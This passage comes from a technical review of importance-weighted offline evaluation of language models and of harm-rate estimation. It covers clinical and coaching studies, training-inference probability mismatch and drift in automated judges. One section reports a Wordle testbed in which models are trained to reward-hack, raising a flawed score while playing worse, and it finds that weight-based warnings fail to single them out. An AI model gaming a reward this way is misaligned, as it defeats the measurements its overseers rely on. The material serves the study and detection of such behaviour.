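Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, combined coarse choices with single-turn estimates. Seven students used a language-model health coach, and the researchers collected 280 ratings of its replies. For each reply, they recorded which tool the coach had used (web search, code, email or none) and whether the answer was concise or detailed. They had to estimate how likely the coach had been to make each choice. At most 0.29% of the weights reached their limit of 50, so the coarse choices kept the weights from growing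 too large. Ozolcer and Bae don't claim that the results measure a policy's long-run value.

Always using a tool got the best combined score, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlapped. It did worse on each of the two components when the researchers estimated them separately, so its lead depended on how they weighted the components for different users. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool was worse on both components, and their estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower. There were only seven users across four groups, an average of fewer than two per group, so this result is a reason to check subgroups but doesn't show how such users respond in general.

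### The sepsis study

Estimates can fail over a whole run even when each choice is coarse. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records to evaluate a system that recommends treatment every four hours. The system chooses from 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. A language model suggests eight of them, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The test set had 500 patients, averaging fewer than ten decisions each.

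| Treatment policy | Effective sample size, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Model of the clinicians' own choices | 500 |
| Random choice | 1.0 |
| Language model without further training | 2.1 |
| Language model with selection | 1.9 |
| Network trained to imitate the clinicians | 2.5 |

The figure of 500 is guaranteed because that model supplied the logged probabilities, so all its ratios are 1. For the nine other policies with reported figures, the effective sample size was between 1.0 and 2.7. The imitating network had the same design as the model of the clinicians and learned from the same records, but it started from different random values and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Over a hospital stay, these small differences reduced the effective sample size from 500 patients to two or three.

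Pei and colleagues report that the selection system improved on the clinicians by 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300, on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1 before a small discount for time. They used a doubly robust estimator, whose outcome model alone gives a difference of 0.118. The other 0.096 comes from the weighted correction. I wouldn't put much trust in the narrow interval, because one patient had two thirds of the total weight in that correction by the end of the stay, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the models. For random treatment, the same method gave a value of −1.50, which is impossible on this scale.

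At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the researchers reduced the 25 choices to five and blended each new policy with the clinicians' own behaviour until the weights were acceptably even. Where they report the effective sample size, it never fell below 97 in groups of about 190 patients. However, blending meant that the evaluated policies were partly the clinicians' own. The selection system's estimated advantage shrank to 0.058, and its interval included zero. In a safety evaluation, blending in the old behaviour would dilute the new behaviour being measured.

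### Can the weights reveal reward hacking?

Weights that become very uneven when a model's behaviour changes might be a warning sign. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests whether this unevenness can reveal reward hacking, in which a model raises its score on a flawed measure while getting worse at the real task. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The flawed measure gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score rewarded finding the word quickly.

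The log held 2,000 games by a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that the author had trained to play properly. The model chose from 156 words and picked at random 15% of the time, so every word had a known probability above zero. The author tried seven times to produce a hacking model by rewarding the flawed measure, but each attempt failed, so the author instead trained models to copy a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. Estimates counted as unreliable when the effective sample size was below 5% of the log.

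| Model under test | Flawed score | True score | Effective sample size, share of log | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | same | about the same | 64% | no |
| Generally worse player | lower | lower | 12% | no |
| Better player | higher | higher | 3% | yes |
| Three hacking models | higher | lower | 0% | yes |

All three hacking models set off the warning, as did the model that had simply become much better at Wordle, but a model that had become worse at the game did not. The effective sample size therefore measured how far the guesses had moved from the logged model's, not whether the change was good or bad. It also collapsed within a few steps, since most of these models needed only about five guesses per game.

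The author then compared one hacking model with a harmless one whose weights had about the same variance. None of six statistics, including the effective sample size and the largest weight, met the standard set in advance for detecting hacking specifically. Another measure looked more promising. It counted how often a model chose words that the logged model would almost never have picked except at random. The share was at most 5% for the harmless models and 15% to 16% for the hacking ones. But it was also 12% for a model that the author had first classed as hacking, a label withdrawn after repeat runs showed no loss in the true score. The measure therefore seems to track unfamiliar guesses more than hacking, and it would miss a model that hacked with familiar words.

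The estimates were accurate where the warning did not trigger. For the worse player, the weighted estimate of the flawed score was 0.365 and the actual score was 0.355, so an evaluator could have rejected that model using only the log. Step-by-step weights need care here because games end at different times. Normalising each turn using only the games still in progress gave an estimate of about 0.5 for the harmless variant, when the actual value was 0.4. Pei and colleagues avoid this error by keeping patients in the calculation at their last weight after their records end.

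The experiment is only a first test, because it used one random seed, one small model and one flawed measure, and the hacking models learned by copying. Still, it gives a clear counterexample to the idea that uneven weights indicate bad behaviour.

### How little is known about agents and harm

None of these studies uses weights to estimate how often a language-model agent causes harm and then checks the estimate against the agent's real behaviour. Ozolcer and Bae measured ratings and tool success, Pei and colleagues measured survival under a fixed set of treatments, and the Wordle test measured game scores. Only the Wordle test could check its estimates by running the new models.

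OpenAI's work measures misbehaviour by generating new replies instead of weighting stored ones, and its checks against later traffic cover only chat. For coding agents, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's simulated and real behaviour and found similar rates. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but report no real rates for comparison. Evaluators worry most about an agent that takes hundreds of steps and does its damage near the end, and the two-action example is a better guide to that case than any of these experiments. Old runs will be almost useless unless the new agent behaves nearly identically at every step, so the evaluator needs new runs in a sandbox.

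## Missing or wrong probabilities, and judges that stop being accurate

The calculations so far mostly assume that the evaluator has the right probability and the right verdict for every stored output. Either can be wrong even when the logged condition covers everything the target produces.

### How small errors grow

An answer's weight is the product of its token ratios, so errors in the ratios compound. If rescoring overstates the target's log probability by 0.002 nats per token, or 0.2% of each token's probability, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times its correct value. The error grows this large because it has the same sign at every token. Independent errors of the same typical size but with random signs would add up to only about 0.06 nats, or 6% of the weight.

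Dividing by the sum of the weights removes a consistent error only if all the answers have the same length. Suppose the target is identical to the logged condition and 1% of answers are harmful. Harmful answers are 1,000 tokens long, and the rest are 100-token refusals. Every weight should be 1, but with the error above, harmful answers get a weight of 7.4 and refusals get 1.2. Plain weighting then gives a harm rate of 7.4%, and self-normalised weighting gives 5.8%. If the error has the opposite sign, plain weighting gives 0.14% and self-normalised weighting gives 0.17%.

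### One model, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute probabilities for training with another. The two programs give slightly different results even with the same model, partly because computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists this among the causes, along with storing intermediate results at lower precision and grouping operations differently.

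*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two kinds of program on text from Qwen3-8B. The token probabilities differed clearly, and at some positions the most probable token also differed. An evaluator who rescored a greedy answer containing such a position would assign the answer a probability of zero, even though the model had produced it.

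In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated text with vLLM, a widely used program, and rescored it with their training software. The training software gave tokens log probabilities that were 0.0008 nats lower on average. The program that generates the text tends to give it the higher average log probability, because it is more likely to draw tokens to which it gives a slightly higher probability than the other program does.

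Over 1,000 tokens, this gap adds up to 0.8 nats. A typical answer is then less than half as probable in the second program as in the first, although the model is the same. If the log weights follow a bell curve, a cache reweighted to an unchanged condition would have an effective sample size of about 20% instead of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that a shift between sampling and scoring may be one reason an exact copy of their logged configuration had an effective sample size of only 26%.

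The evaluator can avoid much of this noise by computing both probabilities with the same program. If that program gives repeatable results, every weight for an unchanged condition is 1, and the estimate equals the cache's own harm rate. Dividing a new program's probabilities by ones that another program recorded months ago is riskier.

Providers also widen the gap when they compress models by storing their numbers at lower precision. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that one training method still worked at more than 200 times the standard gap, or about 0.16 nats per token. Importance weighting is practical only for much smaller gaps. Over a 100-token answer, 0.16 nats per token adds up to 16 nats, and by the e^L rule, correcting for that would take about nine million cached answers. A compressed model is therefore a new condition, even if the provider sells it under the old name.

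The gap is more erratic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a program uses, and the effect spreads through the later layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the differences in an ordinary model were about the size of rounding errors, while a mixture-of-experts model had occasional huge ones. If p is a token's probability in the training program, the ratio k between the two programs' probabilities satisfies

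k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1),

where ε is the difference in log odds. The same disagreement therefore changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a near-certain one. After further training of the mixture-of-experts model, the average squared ratio for a single token was above 22, when it would be 1 if the programs agreed. As importance weights, those ratios would reduce the effective sample size to about a twentieth after one token. A few extreme tokens account for most of that average, so the exact figure is uncertain.

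A direct test is to generate a few hundred answers under the logged condition, record their probabilities and rescore them. Yu, Wang and colleagues used a similar check to compare programs, and checking six configurations took 24 minutes on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues also measure the effective sample size on fresh outputs, where it can already be below 100%, and use that value as the baseline for later drops.

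### Gaps in the record

Many evaluators can't rescore stored answers, because commercial interfaces often return text without probabilities. An interface may also report probabilities for the text it generates but not for user-supplied text. The evaluator can then log each answer's probability when it is generated but can't get its probability under the target.

Tokenisation causes a less obvious problem because caches often store text instead of tokens. A model may be able to write "unsafe" either as one token or as "un" followed by "safe", and the text's full probability is the sum of the probabilities of both splits. When the evaluator tokenises the stored text again, the software returns its standard split, which may not be the one the model generated. Models with different tokenisers can still be compared on the probability of the whole text, but not token by token. The evaluator must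 also include the probability of the token that ends the answer, because otherwise the calculation also counts longer answers that begin with the same text.

Sampling settings are easy to leave out when rescoring. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the probability a program reports may not be the one it used to draw the token. Suppose the cached outputs were sampled at temperature 0.7, and at some step the model had two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. The software drew the likelier option with probability 95.8%. An evaluator who uses 90% instead makes an error of 0.063 nats each time that option appears, about thirty times the error in the 1,000-token example.

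The record may also lack the system prompt. A provider can insert an instruction or the current date before every conversation, and an outsider who doesn't know the exact wording will rescore the answers under the wrong condition.

Silent model updates are easier for the developer to handle than for outsiders. Tong and colleagues point out that the pooled weights described earlier don't depend on which version wrote a particular answer. A developer who kept every version and knows how many answers each one produced can therefore compute the weights without version labels on individual answers. Without those counts, this doesn't work. Some training systems replace the model partway through an answer, and the right denominator then combines token probabilities from different versions.

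### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and a cache may contain only the answer. The answer's probability is then a sum over every chain of reasoning r that could have led to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

The weight is the ratio of two such sums, one for each condition, and the answer alone is not enough to compute either.

Suppose a model reasons before answering and concludes either that a question is for a chemistry lesson or that it could help someone cause harm. A certain answer has a probability of 50% after the first conclusion and 1% after the second. The model reaches the first conclusion 10% of the time under the old system prompt and 40% of the time under the new one. The answer's probability therefore rises from 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9% to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 1% = 20.6%, so its weight is 20.6 / 5.9 ≈ 3.5. All of this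 change comes from the reasoning, which nobody stored. Rescoring the answer directly after the prompt would instead measure how likely the model is to give it without reasoning.

In principle, the evaluator could estimate a stored answer's probability under each condition by generating new chains of reasoning, computing the answer's probability after each one, and averaging the results. With a long answer, nearly every chain makes the exact wording extremely unlikely, so a few chains dominate the average. This method also requires running the target under both conditions, and an evaluator who can do that could collect new answers instead.

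Storing the reasoning solves the problem in theory, because the evaluator can then weight it together with the answer. In the example, the weight is 4 if the model took the first line of reasoning and 0.67 if it took the second, and these average to 3.5 over the reasoning that led to the stored answer. The evaluator needs the original tokens, because it can't calculate the weight from a summary. Long reasoning is also still hard to correct for. If two programs running the same model differ by 0.0008 nats per token, the difference over 10,000 tokens of reasoning is 8 nats, and correcting for it would take about 3,000 cached answers.

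### Training a classifier to estimate the weights

An evaluator without probabilities can estimate the weights from examples. The method is to mix n logged outputs with N target outputs and train a classifier to tell which condition each came from. Among outputs like y, the expected ratio of target to logged examples is N · p(y | x) to n · q(y | x), so

p(y | x) / q(y | x) = (n/N) × (probability of "target") / (probability of "logged").

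With 1,000 logged and 2,000 target outputs, if the classifier assigns an answer an 80% probability of being from the target, the answer has odds of 4 and a weight of 4 × 1,000/2,000 = 2.

The classifier needs a sample of target outputs but no verdicts on them. It works best when outputs from the two conditions are hard to tell apart. If the new model opens every answer with a characteristic phrase, the classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, and every logged answer gets a weight near zero. Hiding such phrases from the classifier helps if they have nothing to do with harm. But if too much of each answer is hidden, the classifier can miss a change from harmless to harmful content. Rare harms are difficult either way, because the classifier has few harmful examples to learn their odds from.

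### OTROPE

*OTROPE*, the embedding method introduced in the discussion of overlap, also needs target outputs. It chooses weights that make the old labelled outputs, taken together, resemble the new ones as closely as possible. "Optimal transport" is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, and here the cost is the distance between embeddings. Write f for an automatic judge's verdict. With N new outputs and n labelled old ones, the estimate is

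Ĥ = (average of f over the new outputs) + Σ wᵢ · (hᵢ − fᵢ),

where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

Without the smoothing that the method adds for computation, each of the N new answers gives 1/N of the total weight to the nearest labelled old answer. If three of four new answers are nearest to old answer A and the fourth is nearest to B, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25. The method therefore corrects the judge on each new answer by the judge's error on the nearest old one.

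This works if old answers lie near all the new ones in the embedding space and the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. The second assumption is doubtful for harm, as is the smoothness assumption discussed under overlap. If the judge is accurate enough, the estimate is still right even when the weights are poor, which is a form of double robustness. But the guarantee for the weights is very weak, because one term in the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/24) or more slowly for the datasets in the experiments. Halving that term would take at least about 17 million times as many labels.

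The main experiments estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers over other models' answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the 1,600 labelled answers came from Koala-13B, a much weaker model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 1,400 labels were for answers from three open models. Five small language models judged the answers, and another model combined their verdicts.

| Average error, in percentage points | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
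|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights alone | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Doubly robust, with classifier weights | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Judge with an unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in each case, and the classifier weights were useless on their own. The larger error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is consistent with a check of how closely its answers overlap with the labelled ones. For 94% of Claude's answers, the nearest labelled answer was more than twice as far away as the nearest other Claude answer. This was true of none of the GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo answers. An evaluator can run this check without new labels.

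OTROPE's best results depended on the choice of embedding. The experiments compressed each embedding to 128 numbers, and compressing to 64 instead raised the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 1.0 to 7.6 points. The unweighted correction had an error of 8.0 points in the same test, so OTROPE lost most of its advantage. Someone evaluating a new model wouldn't know which setting was better. In a simulation where OTROPE did very well, the researchers had given it an embedding with exactly the features that determined the outcome.

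Since OTROPE requires target outputs, people could label some of them instead. A hundred labels would give an average error of about 3.4 points for GPT-4, 3.9 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For two of the three models, that is better than OTROPE achieved with over a thousand old labels. OTROPE is worth considering when even a hundred new labels cannot be obtained, but errors of 1 to 10 points are too large for estimating rare harms, and the experiments covered only single answers, not conversations.

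### When the judge's errors change

Correct weights don't fix errors in the cached verdicts. If an automatic judge produced those verdicts, perfect weighting gives the share of the target's answers that the judge would flag. That share equals the harm rate only if the judge's false alarms and misses are equally common among the target's answers. A new system prompt can change this by changing how the answers are written. For example, a judge that flags a harmful recipe when it is stated plainly may miss the same recipe inside a story.

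Landesberg and Narayan note that automatic judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. When they added answer length to their calibration, the share of configuration pairs ranked correctly rose from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the errors in the scores themselves did not shrink.

Their audit takes about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each condition and checks whether the judge's calibrated scores differ from them on average. In their benchmark, calibration on the standard configuration passed the audit for the copy, for a larger model and for a changed system prompt. It failed for a configuration that gave deliberately poor and confusing answers, where the calibrated scores were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Every configuration had received the same prompts, so a check for changes in the prompts would not have detected the failure.

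The audit is much weaker for rare harm. Suppose 1% of the target's answers are harmful and the judge misses half of them. A random sample of 200 answers contains, on average, one harmful answer that the judge missed, and 37% of samples contain none. Labelling the flagged answers separately from the rest helps. If the judge flags 100 of 10,000 answers, an expert can read all 100 and a random 200 of the others. But if those 200 contain no harm, the rate among the unflagged answers could still be as high as about 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels.

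An average difference of zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as a judge that is too lenient on medical questions and too strict on legal ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the difference separately at different levels of the judge's score. If the audit fails, they recommend recalibrating on labels from the new condition, or else not reporting an absolute score. They warn that adding the measured difference to the estimate corrects only the average. For a harm rate, though, the average is what the evaluator wants, so this correction is reasonable if the interval includes the uncertainty from the small audit.

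A change in the harm rate alone can make a calibration inaccurate, as in the earlier example of reused labels. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on comparisons of two answers, where about 51% of the test cases were positive. Calibrating on a set with 30% positive cases made the estimates 14 points too low, and a set with 70% made them 14 points too high. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed within 0.7 points on average. When the calibration and test sets had the same mix, however, its typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for calibration. The correction is therefore safer if a change might raise the harm rate substantially.

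The choice of judge can also favour one condition. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to programming problems, its calibrated scores were 0.065 too high on average. A judge behind a commercial interface may change between the old and new verdicts. An evaluator can detect such a change by rerunning the current judge on the old expert-labelled answers, where any change in error rates must come from the judge.
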